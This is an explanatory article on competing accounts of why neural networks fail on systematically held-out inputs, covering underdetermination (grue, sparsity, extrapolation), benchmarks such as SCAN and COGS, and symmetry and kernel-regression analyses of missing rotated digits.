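# Why neural networks fail under systematic distribution shift: competing explanations

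## What systematic distribution shift is and how it is tested

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training gives the network example inputs with their correct answers and adjusts the weights step by step to bring its outputs closer to those answers. Researchers usually hold back some examples, called the test set, and measure the network's accuracy on them after training. This matters because a network with enough weights can get every training example right simply by storing it.

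A probability distribution describes how often each possible input occurs. In-distribution inputs come from the same distribution as the training examples, and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs come from a different one. Systematic distribution shift is a kind of OOD test in which the inputs come from a whole region, or a whole kind of combination, that the training data lack, while the rule linking input to answer stays the same. The missing region is called the gap. A network can score close to 100% in distribution and very badly in the gap, and researchers disagree about why.

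### Why learning theory gives no guarantee in the gap

The standard theory of machine learning assumes that training and test examples share one distribution. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, calls this assumption a contract. While it holds, theorems can limit how far a network's error on new inputs will stray from its error on the training set. Once the test inputs follow a different distribution Q instead of the training distribution P, an extra term appears:

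error on Q = error on P + Δ

The classical theorems concern the error on P. They contain nothing about Δ, the price of changing distributions.

The situation is worse for a gap, as Zhao's short proof shows. Let A be a region that occurs in testing but never in training. Take two rules that give the same answers everywhere outside A and opposite answers inside it. Both rules produce the same training data, so any learner produces the same function in either case, and that function must be wrong on A for at least one of the rules. More training data from P would not help, since none of it falls in A.

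A network may still succeed in the gap, but not because of the data alone. It also needs an inductive bias, which makes it prefer one rule over another when both fit the training data equally well.

### Random and systematic holdouts

Most tests are less demanding than this. In the simplest design, a random holdout, researchers shuffle all their examples and set some aside. A common task is modular addition, which works like addition on a clock face. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) follows the usual set-up, training on a random half of all pairs of numbers on a 97-hour clock and using the other half for validation. As Zhao points out, such a split involves no distribution shift. The missing entries in the addition table are scattered evenly among the ones the network has seen.

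A network can fail even on randomly held-out inputs long after it has fit its training data. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, trained 20 small networks on addition modulo 31. During a stretch of training fixed in advance, every network got all its training pairs right, while accuracy on the held-out pairs rose from zero to above 90%. Researchers call this delay grokking. It complicates the study of generalization gaps, because a network that fails on held-out inputs early in training may not yet have learned the rule for any inputs.

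A systematic holdout removes examples according to a pattern, such as every sum with a certain number in a certain position, or every sentence that uses a certain verb in a longer phrase. Random selection would almost never produce such a test. In a table of ten rows and ten columns, removing ten cells at random would empty a whole row about once in 1.7 trillion tries.

### The addition table with a missing row

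There are 100 sums a + b in which a and b are digits from 0 to 9. A network trains on 90 of them and is tested on the ten that have 7 as the first digit, from 7+0 to 7+9. The network still sees 7 as the second digit in nine training sums, such as 0+7 and 1+7. The tenth such sum, 7+7, is in the test set.

Nine of the ten missing sums appear in the training data with their digits swapped. For example, 7+3 is missing, but 3+7 is included. The exception is 7+7, which stays the same when its digits are swapped. A learner that stores the 90 training answers, and has built in only the principle that order does not matter, can therefore answer the other nine sums but not 7+7. A learner that works out one value for each digit and uses it in either position can answer all ten, because it can infer from 0+7 = 7 and 1+7 = 8 that a 7 adds seven, and therefore that 7+7 = 14.

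An intermediate learner gives each digit two separate values, one for first place and one for second, and answers with their sum. The 90 training sums then determine everything except the first-place value of 7, which can be any number without changing the training answers. In the missing row, each of the learner's answers is correctly one larger than the last, but all ten may be off by the same amount. One sum from that row would be enough to determine the missing value.

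| Learner | What it has to work with in the missing row | Cells it can fill |
|---|---|---|
| Plain lookup table | Nothing | 0 |
| Separate values for each place | The right spacing, with one unknown constant | 0 for certain |
| Lookup table plus the order principle | The mirror images | 9 |
| One value per digit, used in both places | The value of 7 | 10 |

*Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) reports the closest real experiment. It compares a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, with matrix completion, a family of methods that fill in a partly empty table by assuming it has a simple structure. These methods cannot recover an empty row, for the reason just given, but the transformer could do better. It learned to add three-digit numbers from data in which the digit 5 never appeared in one position (units, tens or hundreds). On sums with a 5 in that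 position, its accuracy ranged from 66% to 94%, depending on the position and on the order in which it wrote the digits of the answer. The lowest score came from leaving 5 out of the units, where a network trained on complete data scored 99.9%. So the network carried over much, but not all, of what it had learned about 5 in other positions.

What a network learns about a 7 in first place depends on how the digits are encoded. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan use a common scheme with one block of inputs for each place, where each digit switches on a single input in its block. A 7 in first place then has its own input, which stays at zero throughout training because that row is missing. Gradient training changes a weight in proportion to the input it acts on, so the weights attached to this input keep their random starting values, or shrink towards zero if training includes a penalty on large weights.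 If a network instead uses one shared description of 7 for both places, the nine sums with 7 in second place train that description. Either network could score 100% on the 90 training sums.

### Four explanations of a failure

Suppose a network gets all 90 training sums right but most of the missing row wrong. Researchers have offered four explanations for such failures, and more than one can be true at once.

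Perhaps the data did not determine the rule. The 90 sums fit both a + b and the rule "a + b, except that the answer is 0 whenever a is 7" equally well. If nothing else favoured plain addition, there was no reason for the network to learn it rather than the other rule.

The network may instead lack a symmetry of the task, which is a change to the input that leaves the right answer the same or changes it in a known way. In addition problems, swapping the two digits is a symmetry. A network without it treats 7+3 and 3+7 as unrelated questions. Similarly, an image classifier may misread handwritten digits at rotations absent from its training data.

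Another possible cause is pattern matching, which means answering a new input by swapping in fragments that behaved identically in the training data. No training sum shows a 7 in first place behaving like another number, so the row lies outside the network's coverage, the set of inputs that such swaps can reach. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) note in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* that language models often succeed by pattern matching and that researchers also link it to their out-of-distribution failures.

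The last explanation is that training led the network to rely on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in training but not under the shift. The table alone has no obvious shortcut, but it would have one if each training sum were printed in a colour that encodes its answer and the missing row were printed in random colours. A network could then use the colours to get all 90 training sums right without adding. Zhao observes that such a feature may be easier to learn than the intended one, and that there is no way to tell from the training data that it is unreliable if it works equally well throughout them.

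### Flawed algorithm or too little evidence?

These explanations raise the question of whether a failure is due to the training evidence or to the network's algorithm. A solution is under-evidenced if it fails because the training data fit several rules and nothing favoured the intended one. If the data and a reasonable inductive bias together pointed to the right rule and the network still failed, its algorithm is flawed.

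The addition table shows why this is hard to settle from the failure alone. Leaving the digit 7 aside, the training data contain 36 pairs of sums that differ only in the order of their digits, and both sums in each pair have the same answer. Inferring that a 37th pair will also agree requires an inductive bias. Most people would find the 36 pairs ample evidence that order does not matter, so a network that still misses 7+3 looks defective to them. But a learner that treats the two places as unrelated has seen no evidence about a 7 in first place, so its wrong answers contradict nothing in the data. Much of the dispute is over what counts as "reasonable". Experimenters can partly address this question with full-data pretraining, which means training the network on all 100 sums before training it on the restricted 90.

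### SCAN and the argument over fair tests

The same dispute recurs throughout the history of systematic tests. Lake and Baroni (2017) introduced the best-known early test, SCAN, in *Generalization without Systematicity*. It is a set of 20,910 simple navigation commands, each of which the network must translate into a sequence of actions. For example, "jump thrice" becomes three jumps. They trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time and were then the standard tool for machine translation.

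When a random fifth of the commands was held out, the best network got 99.8% of them right. Even with only 4% of the commands in training, accuracy was about 93%. In the systematic test, the network was trained on "jump" only as a command on its own, along with every combination of the other verbs, such as "walk twice" and "run around left". On combinations that contained "jump", the best of 180 network designs scored 1.2%. The same test with "turn left" in place of "jump" gave 90.3%. Lake and Baroni attribute the difference to the training data, where the action of turning left also occurred in the answers to many other commands, such as "walk left", but the jumping action occurred only in the answer to "jump" itself.

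Lake and Baroni thought this was a flawed algorithm, because the training data showed, in many combinations, what words like "twice" and "and" do to the other verbs. They conceded that a network might lack evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking, so they added some combinations with "jump" to the training data. Adding eight raised accuracy on the rest to only 38.3%, and adding 32 raised it to 88.4%. A learner that already had the rule and lacked only the fact that "jump" is a verb like "walk" should not need 32 examples, though the added examples did fix most of the failure.

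*Jump to better conclusions* (2018), written in direct response to SCAN, aimed to show that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation. *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* (2019) proposed that the training data in a fair test should show how every function acts on every intermediate value, since otherwise some functions are underdetermined. By that standard, the addition table with its missing row is an unfair test, because no training sum starts with 7.

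In *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) reply that this standard for a fair test is too strict. People understand sentences whose structure is new to them, so it is fair to ask the same of a network. Their experiments suggest that networks can learn to do this partly from indirect evidence. In one test, phrases like "the cake on the plate" appear only as objects in the training sentences and as subjects in the test sentences. Transformers scored 0%. When the training data also contained a different kind of phrase ("a man painting the spaceship") in both roles, average accuracy rose to 32%, although results varied widely between runs. When the new phrases appeared only as subjects, accuracy was only 0.2%. The improvement apparently came from seeing other phrases in both roles. Moisio and colleagues cite a similar result from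 Patel and colleagues (2022), who found that adding more verbs to SCAN let networks handle the held-out "jump". This suggests that the original failure was due more to SCAN's small number of verbs than to a fixed defect in such networks.

### What such tests miss

Qi, Ye and Bian (2026) argue in *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?* that these tests are too easy in another respect. A SCAN command already lists the actions and their order, so the network only has to carry them out. In their task, the network sees two six-by-six boards of digits and must find a sequence of operations, such as shifting a row or rotating a small block, that turns one board into the other. Many of the test problems include operations that largely cancel each other's effects, which hides the steps.

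Qi and colleagues trained seven transformers on 30 million problems that took one to nine operations. The largest solved 79.6% of an ordinary held-out test, but only 55.3% of the new problems and 15.8% of the hardest third of them. Most problems in that third need more than nine operations, so the 15.8% reflects both hidden interactions and greater length. But accuracy on the two tests also differed for problems of the lengths used in training.

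Two variants of the test help locate the difficulty. When the operations acted on separate parts of the board and hardly interfered with one another, the largest network solved 78.4% of problems, about as many as on the ordinary test. When the network received every operation except the last, it solved 65.3%. Qi and colleagues conclude that either simplification reduces the task to an ordinary held-out test. When the operations are supplied, this holds for the largest network only if a problem counts as solved when any of its eight best attempts works. The evidence about interference is stronger, and it bears directly on the addition table, where each digit contributes its value regardless of the other. A network that fills in the table's missing row has reused a value in a new place, but this doesn't show whether it could handle parts that change one another's effects.

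## The view that the training data do not settle the rule

When several rules fit the training data equally well, a network can fail on inputs where those rules disagree, even if its algorithm is not flawed. The problem of choosing among rules that fit the same data is older than neural networks.

### Grue and the red pixel

The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed the puzzle in 1946 and later gave it its best-known form with an invented word, "grue". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* entry defines a thing as grue if it is examined before a certain future time t and is green, or is not examined before t and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue, so the observations support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally. But the two statements imply different colors for an emerald first examined after t, which will be blue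 if all emeralds are grue.

Goodman argued that we cannot reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a date, since whether a definition needs a date depends on which words we start with. He added the word "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before t and green otherwise. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before t, and bleen otherwise". The two vocabularies are symmetrical, so grammar and logic give no reason to prefer ours.

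*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) gives a modern version of this problem. A network learns to tell photos of cats from photos of dogs, and in every training photo the top-left pixel happens to be red. One rule that fits the training photos perfectly is "answer cat for cats and dog for dogs". Another is "cat XOR pixel colour", which gives the same answers when the pixel is red but swaps them when it is yellow, so it is always wrong on photos with a yellow pixel. A network can represent one rule almost as easily as the other. Nobody expects a real classifier to learn the second rule, but the classical theorems about learning cannot explain why it doesn't.

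In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) show by counting that a very large number of rules can fit the same training data. If there are n possible inputs and k possible answers, and the training data cover m of the inputs, k^(n−m) rules fit the data. For any input outside the training data, the same number of these rules give each of the k answers. The addition table with a missing row has 100 inputs, 19 possible answers (0 to 18) and 90 training sums, so 19^10 completed tables (about 6.1 trillion) fit the data. Only one nineteenth of them give 10 as the answer to 7+3.

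### A theorem about rules that use few features

Aaronson and colleagues propose that a learner should prefer rules that depend on few features of the input. In their model of the grue riddle, each stone has two features: the time, and whether it is an emerald or a sapphire. The rule "emeralds are green" uses only the second feature, while the grue rule uses both.

A rule is k-sparse if it depends on at most k of the n features. The learner does not need to know in advance which k features matter. If the true rule is k-sparse, then with high probability every k-sparse rule that fits all the training examples has an error of at most ε, provided that the number of examples is at least about

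(d + k log n) / ε

This leaves out a constant and a further logarithmic factor. The term d measures how flexible the rules are for a fixed set of k features. Formally, it is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. The term k log n comes from having to search for the right features.

The first part of the proof shows that, with enough examples, the learned rule probably has an error of at most ε on the training distribution. A rule with a larger error is unlikely to get a long run of random examples right, and there are few enough sparse rules that probably none of the bad ones fits all the examples. The second part extends the result to a different test distribution. Let A be the set of features used by at least one of the true rule and the learned rule. Whether the two rules disagree on an input depends only on the features in A. If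 those features have the same joint distribution in training and testing, the rules disagree equally often in both, however the other features change.

Suppose images have 1,000 features, each on or off, and the true rule uses at most two of them. There are 499,500 pairs of features and 16 yes-or-no rules for each pair, which gives at most 7,992,000 candidates. A candidate that is wrong more than 5% of the time classifies m random examples all correctly with probability below 0.95^m. With 400 examples, the chance that any such candidate fits them all is below 1%. With a million features, 670 examples are enough for the same guarantee.

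Now suppose that the true rule is "feature 1 is on", and that feature 2 is off in all 400 examples. The rule "feature 1 XOR feature 2" is also 2-sparse and fits every example. If feature 2 is always on in testing, this rule is always wrong, even though the distribution of feature 1 is unchanged. The training and test distributions must therefore match on the features of the learned rule as well as those of the true rule. A learner that chose the 1-sparse rule "feature 1 is on" would still be correct in testing.

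Sparsity does not always distinguish between rules that fit the training data. If every cat photo also carried a watermark, "has a watermark" would be as sparse as "is a cat". The shortcut explanation addresses this kind of problem. The theorem also does not help with the missing row of the addition table, because the sum depends on both digits and the row therefore differs from the training data in a feature that matters. Aaronson and colleagues have a version of the theorem for partly overlapping distributions, in which the number of examples needed grows roughly in inverse proportion to the overlap. If sums starting with 7 made up 1% of the training data, a learner tested only on them might need about a hundred times as many examples, and no number would be enough if those sums never occurred.

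Goodman's point about vocabulary also raises the question of what counts as a feature. The first layer of a network usually mixes its inputs together, so a rule that depends on one pixel may depend on hundreds of the mixed values. Aaronson and colleagues therefore extend the theorem to rules that depend on a few weighted sums of the inputs, whichever sums those are. Training and test data need to match only in those sums and can differ in every other direction. However, the number of examples needed now grows in proportion to n instead of log n. The extension also covers only linear mixing, and replacing "green" and "blue" with "grue" and "bleen" is not a linear change.

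An experiment with census data suggests that sparsity matters in practice, though it used a linear classifier rather than a neural network. Aaronson and colleagues trained the classifier to predict whether people in California earned more than $50,000 a year, then tested it on people in Texas. A penalty controlled how many of the 711 available columns it used. With about 102 columns, its accuracy was 87.5% on held-out Californians and 86.8% on Texans. With about 702 columns, it was 87.6% in California but only 77.3% in Texas. The Californian data gave no reason to choose the sparser classifier. Aaronson and colleagues claim only an association between sparsity and accuracy in Texas, since they do not know which features the true rule uses.

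### Rules that agree in training and then diverge

The missing row needs a different analysis because there the relevant input itself falls outside its training range. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) study such cases in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* They ask whether the data identify the process that generated them, that is, whether the data determine how the process continues beyond the training range.

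Proponents of this view give sin(x) as their simplest example. Between −π and π, one degree-nine polynomial differs from it by about 0.2%. Between π and 3π, the difference is roughly 100,000 times larger. Both curves are smooth and have short formulas, so a general preference for smooth or simple curves would not rule out either.

Aguilar and colleagues prove a limit on how well any method can choose between two such candidates using data from the training range alone. Suppose that the candidates differ there by at most ε on average, that each measurement has random noise of size σ, and that there are n measurements. Whatever the method, there is at least one candidate for which its chance of choosing correctly is at most

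Φ(√n · ε / 2σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 200 measurements, ε = 0.071 and σ = 0.5, the limit is 84%. More data raise it, so for noisy measurements this is a shortage that a patient experimenter can cure. For a true gap it is not. Two completions of the addition table agree exactly on the 90 training sums, so ε is zero and the limit is 50%, a coin toss, however often the network trains on those sums.

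The experiments compare identical networks that receive the input in different forms. A network that received x learned the wave with an error of 0.3% in the training range and 155.9% outside it. A network that received sin(x) and cos(x) had an error of 0.3% in both ranges, because these quantities repeat every 2π and the test inputs therefore match inputs the network trained on. This is an extreme case, since one of the new inputs is the answer. The data also contain no noise, so the limit above does not apply, as Aguilar and colleagues acknowledge.

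Aguilar and colleagues ran a less artificial test with real planets. Kepler's third law relates the time a planet takes to orbit its star to its distance from the star and the star's mass, and the relationship becomes linear when each quantity is replaced by its logarithm. They trained on 1,881 planets close to their stars and tested on 481 farther out. A network given the raw quantities had an error of 6.9% on the closer planets and 79.0% on the more distant ones. Linear regression on the logarithms had errors of 4.2% and 3.8%.

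The same pattern appeared with medical images. A network trained to detect tumours on slides from three hospitals scored 0.998 on slides from those hospitals, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.754 on slides from another hospital, which used a different staining process. Correcting for the stain raised this score to 0.984 without any data from that hospital, while a random recolouring lowered it to 0.631.

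The right features were not enough. When Aguilar and colleagues gave a neural network the logarithms for the planets, its error on distant ones was still 60.9%. The logarithms turned the law into a straight line, but nothing made the network extend that line beyond its training data. In another experiment, on functions that repeat in each of d directions, a network with the correct features also needed about 4^d training examples, or about 65,000 for eight directions. With four interacting inputs, supplying the right features for only some of them gave a larger error than supplying none.

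Aguilar and colleagues conclude that correct features are necessary but not sufficient. The claim of necessity calls for some caution because they allow the needed assumption to come from the features, the network's design or its earlier training, so any success can be attributed to one of these after the fact. Their comparisons are more informative than the general claim because they change one ingredient and keep the rest fixed.

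A little extra evidence may be enough to identify the right features. In 300 trials with the wave, ordinary cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the training data, selected the right features from four options 81% of the time. When the held-back data came from a thin strip just outside the training range, the selection was right every time.

### Well-posed and ill-posed holdouts

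If only some gaps in the training data leave the rule open, it should be possible to identify them before training a network. Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts (2025) try to do this for the COGS test in *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks*. In COGS, a network translates English sentences into logical forms, which are formulas that state who did what.

One part of COGS, which Jabbar and colleagues call GenPROPER, holds out names. In training, "Paula" appears only by itself, paired with its logical form, while other names appear as both subjects and objects. The network is then tested on sentences about Paula. Another part, GenPP, holds out a structure, using the test described earlier in which phrases like "on the plate" move from objects to subjects. Transformers that Jabbar and colleagues trained from scratch scored 98% on GenPROPER and 0% on GenPP. On ReCOGS,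 a revision that removes some accidental quirks of the logical forms, they scored 92% and 1%.

Jabbar and colleagues argue that only GenPROPER is well-posed. In that test, the network only has to infer that Paula is a name like the others, and the shape of her logical form supports this. In GenPP, the training data never include the relevant kind of phrase in a subject, so they are consistent with a language that allows such phrases only in objects. Real languages have similar restrictions. English allows "the cat is asleep" but not "the asleep cat", and a learner that had seen adjectives only after "is" could not know which ones can also come before a noun.

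Arguably, the training data even favor the wrong rule. If even 1% of sentences in the language had such a phrase in the subject, the chance of finding none in 1,000 random sentences would be about 1 in 23,000. A learner that assumed its training data were a random sample of the language would therefore have good reason to infer that these phrases cannot appear in subjects. It would be wrong only because the experimenter had removed the sentences where they do.

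To test their account, Jabbar and colleagues changed the evidence in the ReCOGS training data and measured the effect.

| Change to the training data | Tested on | Accuracy without the change | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paula's logical form resembles a verb's | Paula as subject | 92% | 3% |
| Paula's logical form resembles a verb's | Paula as object | 81% | 19% |
| No name ever appears as a subject | Paula as subject | 92% | 22% |
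| No name ever appears as a subject | Paula as object | 81% | 40% |
| Some subjects contain a phrase with "beside" | Phrases inside subjects | 4% | 87% |

Most of these results fit the account well. The last row is the most striking, because phrases with "in" and "on" still appeared only inside objects in training. The fourth row fits less well, because accuracy fell by half even though other names still appeared as objects, which left the evidence about Paula as an object unchanged. The change also made the training set smaller, which may partly explain the drop.

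Moisio and colleagues object that these results show only that GenPP is harder than GenPROPER, not that it is ill-posed. They also argue that adding phrases with "beside" turns it into a different task, in which only the words are new. They are right that a low score cannot prove a task ill-posed, since a bad learner would also score low on a well-posed task. But the case for calling GenPP ill-posed rests mainly on the existence of a rival rule that fits all the data, which does not depend on how any network scores.

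At least one failure seen in transformers also occurs in a different kind of learner, which offers some support for Jabbar and colleagues. *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (2026) describes a system that builds meanings with the operations of a formal grammar. In a single run on COGS, it scored 100% on all 18 tests with familiar structures and new words, but 0% on phrases inside subjects. The paper attributes the failure to an operation that never occurs in the training data.

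People may do better. In experiments by Kim and Smolensky (2024), adults learned a small invented language in which adjectives modified only objects, then had to describe scenes that called for a modified subject. They produced the new structure more often than chance. Jabbar and colleagues answer that these adults already knew at least one language, so they were not learning from scratch. When Jabbar and colleagues fine-tuned T5, a language model pretrained on ordinary text, it scored 76% on the ReCOGS version of GenPP. Its pretraining text almost certainly included subjects with modifying phrases, though not the logical forms.

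### If every dataset leaves the rule open

The counting argument alone cannot explain why networks fail. If the ten missing cells of the addition table are scattered at random instead of forming a row, 19^10 tables still fit the other 90 sums. Yet networks often do well on scattered cells and badly on whole regions. If having several rules that fit the data were enough to cause failure, networks would fail in both cases. Defenders of this view must therefore also explain why people, and sometimes networks, choose correctly when they do.

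Past experience with other learning problems does not settle the rule either. Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same count applies to a series of learning problems, in which the earlier ones leave every possibility open for the next. They illustrate this with a toy model of evolution. Each creature is born with a fixed rule that assigns one of 19 outputs to each of 19 inputs. It receives one input a day and survives only if its output equals that input. Suppose the first generation contains every possible rule in equal numbers. After three days with different inputs, only one in 19 of the survivors will pass a test on a new input on the fourth day. Selection helps with new inputs only if the population starts out with more of some rules than others.

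The best reply is that data count as evidence only relative to an inductive bias. The learner with separate first-place and second-place values for each digit cannot determine a missing row of ten sums, because one of its values remains unknown. If the same learner is instead missing ten sums at random, the other 90 almost always determine them.

Aguilar and colleagues make a similar point about smoothness. Assuming that a curve is smooth lets a learner fill small gaps between known points, but helps little in distant regions. Data from just beyond the training range can distinguish between two rival curves, but without some assumption they do not constrain the values at points that are still missing.

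The usual proposal for a good bias is a preference for simple rules, but which rules are simple depends on the language used to describe them, as Goodman's two vocabularies show. Ebtekar and colleagues add that one can describe any preference among rules as a preference for simple ones by giving the favoured rules short names. Even in a fixed language, the simplest rule that fits the training data may be wrong. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) gives the example of learning to recognise strings made of some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s. If training covers every string of up to four symbols, the rule "accept only 01 and 0011" classifies them all correctly but wrongly rejects 000111.

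Goodman answered that "green" beats "grue" because people have used it in far more predictions, a property he called entrenchment. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) connects this with evolution, in that recognising green things, unlike grue things, was useful to our ancestors. Ebtekar and colleagues propose measuring simplicity relative to everything a learner already has available. They prove that another method can predict better than this ideal only to the extent that its program already contains information about the answers. This would help to explain why adults do well on tests that a network with random starting weights fails, and such failures do not show that the network's algorithm is flawed.

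A bias that helps in one case can hurt in another. Aguilar and colleagues gave TimesFM, a pretrained forecasting model, part of the sine wave, with no helpful features. It continued the wave with an error of 8.9%, compared with 155.9% for the network trained from scratch. When the data came from the polynomial, TimesFM still forecast a wave, and its error was 99.8%.

The claim that a network lacked evidence is testable only if it names the bias in advance. Some biases can be stated with mathematical precision, as in a theorem about rules that depend on whether two symbols are identical. The claim also predicts that training runs which agree on the training data may disagree on inputs the data don't cover, and that a few well-chosen examples should determine which rule the network learns. The phrases with "beside" fit the second prediction. SCAN fits it less well, since most of the failure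 remained after eight combinations with "jump" were added to the training data. Anyone who attributes this to a lack of evidence has to say which bias would make eight examples too few.

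## The view that networks lack the symmetries of the task

A symmetry is an inductive bias that researchers can state exactly, so claims about it are easier to test than claims about a general preference for simple rules. The account of failure is also more specific. On this view, the inputs in the gap are transformed versions of inputs the network already handles correctly, and the network fails because nothing in it connects the two.

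### Orbits and equivariant networks

Rotating a handwritten 5 in 45-degree steps produces eight different pictures, counting the original. These pictures form the orbit of that 5, the set of all versions of an input that a symmetry produces. A computer stores each picture as a list of pixel values, so each is a point in a space with one dimension per pixel, and the orbit is a ring of eight points. Someone else's 5 has its own ring, and so does every 7. A classifier with this rotation symmetry gives the same answer for every picture in a ring, so if it learns to classify one correctly, it also classifies the other seven correctly.

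King, Mixon and colleagues (2026), in *Transversal Pooling Neural Networks*, distinguish two forms that a symmetry can take. A function is invariant if transforming the input leaves the output unchanged, as when a rotated 5 still gets the label "5". It is equivariant if transforming the input transforms the output in a matching way. Finding the centre of a digit is equivariant, because moving the digit moves its centre by the same amount. If g·x is the transformed version of x, the two conditions are

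f(g·x) = f(x) (invariant)

f(g·x) = g·f(x) (equivariant)

An equivariant architecture is built to satisfy the second condition whatever values its weights take. The convolutional network, long the standard design for images, does this for shifts. It slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image and records the response at each position. If the digit moves three pixels to the right, so does the map of responses. Averaging the map over all positions, called global average pooling, then removes the location and makes the final answer invariant.

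The same idea works for rotation. A network can apply twelve copies of each filter, each turned 30 degrees further than the last, and keep only the strongest response anywhere in the image. Turning the image by 30 degrees moves each copy's responses to the next copy, so the strongest response stays the same.

### A digit with one pose missing

Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, ask whether ordinary networks can learn a symmetry that isn't built into them. They compare such a network to a child who handles toys in every position but sees heavy furniture in only a few. The question is whether a network with the same experience would recognise a wardrobe lying on its side.

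Perin and Deny used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and made rotated copies of every image at equally spaced angles. They then picked one digit, such as 5, and removed all its upright images from the training data, keeping the 5s in other poses and the other nine digits in every pose. They set aside a random tenth of the remaining images as the ordinary test set and used the upright 5s as the out-of-distribution (OOD) test. They repeated this with each of the ten digits as the incomplete class. They compared three architectures: a multilayer perceptron, which connects every unit in one layer to every unit in the next; a convolutional network; and a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and relates them to one another.

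With eight angles, all three networks did about as well on the ordinary test as on the training data, but considerably worse on the missing pose. More than 1,000 passes through the training data did not produce a delayed improvement, known as grokking. In tests with 2 to 64 angles, Perin and Deny found that accuracy on the missing pose rose with the number of angles for every architecture, and that all of them succeeded once there were enough. The nearest training poses of a 5 are 45 degrees away from upright with eight angles, but less than six degrees away with 64.

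Most people would say the data contained plenty of evidence, since nine digits appeared in all eight poses, the tenth appeared in seven, and the missing images made up only about one in 80 of the total. But rotation is not a perfect symmetry of handwritten digits. When 9 was the incomplete class, the training data included upside-down 6s labelled "6", which look much like the missing upright 9s, so classifying those 9s as "6" was consistent with the training data. The same problem arises in reverse when 6 is the incomplete class. The other eight digits have no such close lookalike, so this ambiguity can explain only part of the average failure.

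### Why wide networks rely on neighbours

Perin and Deny explain the result with a theory of very wide networks. If each layer has an unlimited number of units and the starting weights have a suitable scale, the weights in the inner layers hardly change during training. Jacot and colleagues proved in 2018 that training such a network amounts to kernel regression. A kernel is a function that measures the similarity of two inputs. To label a new input, kernel regression takes a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights that depend on how similar the new input is to each training input and how similar the training inputs are to one another. The architecture determines the kernel, and training does not change it.

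Now take images of two digits, A and B, each at N equally spaced angles. Label every A +1 and every B −1, and arrange the 2N images in a ring so that As and Bs alternate. A square table K lists the similarity of every pair of images. In the ideal case, where each A lies midway between its neighbouring Bs, the similarity of two images depends only on how many places apart they are in the ring. Each row of K is then the previous row shifted by one place, so K is a circulant matrix.

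Any list of numbers around the ring is a sum of waves, from a constant up to the fastest wave, which alternates between +1 and −1. Multiplying a wave of frequency k by the circulant matrix K only rescales it, by a factor λ_k that represents the kernel's power at that frequency. A kernel that assigns high similarity to nearby points has high power at low frequencies and little at high ones. The correct labels alternate, so they are the fastest wave, with frequency N.

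Suppose that one image of A is missing from training. Kernel regression gives it the label that makes yᵀK⁻¹y as small as possible, where y is the full list of labels. Let ε be the amount by which this label falls short of the correct one. Setting the derivative to zero gives

ε = (K⁻¹y)₀ / (K⁻¹)₀₀

where y now contains the correct labels and 0 marks the place of the missing image. Because the labels form the fastest wave, multiplying them by K⁻¹ just divides them by λ_N, so the numerator is 1/λ_N. The denominator is a diagonal entry of the inverse matrix, which for a circulant matrix equals the average of 1/λ_k over all frequencies. The error is therefore a ratio of inverse powers:

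ε = (1/λ_N) / (average of 1/λ_k)

The predicted label is 1 − ε, which has the correct sign whenever ε is below 1.

For example, a ring of four images can contain digits A and B, each upright and upside down. Every image has similarity 1 to itself, s to both images of the other digit, and t to the other image of the same digit. The first row of K is then (1, s, t, s). The four powers are 1 + 2s + t, 1 − t, 1 − 2s + t and 1 − t, and the third is the power of the alternating wave.

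If s is 0.5 and t is 0.2, the powers are 2.2, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8. Their inverses are about 0.45, 1.25, 5 and 1.25, with an average of 1.99. The error is 5/1.99, or 2.51, and the predicted label is −1.51, so the learner confidently takes the missing A for a B. Other similarities give other results:

| Similarity to the other digit (s) | Similarity to its own rotated copy (t) | Error (ε) | Predicted label (correct: +1) |
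|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.51 | −1.51 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 1 (limit) | 0 | 1 |

The prediction improves when the two digits are less alike or when a digit is more like its own rotated copy. Evidence of the symmetry does not help. B appears in both poses with the same label, which should suggest that turning a digit over does not change what it is. But removing the upside-down B in the first case raises the predicted label from −1.51 to −0.60, because the learner treats it as just another nearby image with the wrong label.

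Perin and Deny draw the same conclusion more generally. Wide networks succeed on a missing pose when the classes are distinct and the orbits are dense, because the missing image then has close neighbours of its own class, not because the networks have learned that rotation leaves the label unchanged.

Real digits do not alternate neatly around a ring, so Perin and Deny averaged the entries of K along each diagonal before applying the formula. They admit that this step has no justification in advance. The formula still closely tracked the exact kernel-regression error for random pairs of digits, and roughly matched the errors of trained networks of ordinary width. They then extended it to all ten digits, with 13 examples of each. The predicted accuracy on the missing pose rose gradually with the number of angles, as did the accuracy of an ordinary perceptron. If the perceptron had learned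 rotation at some point, its accuracy would more likely have jumped suddenly.

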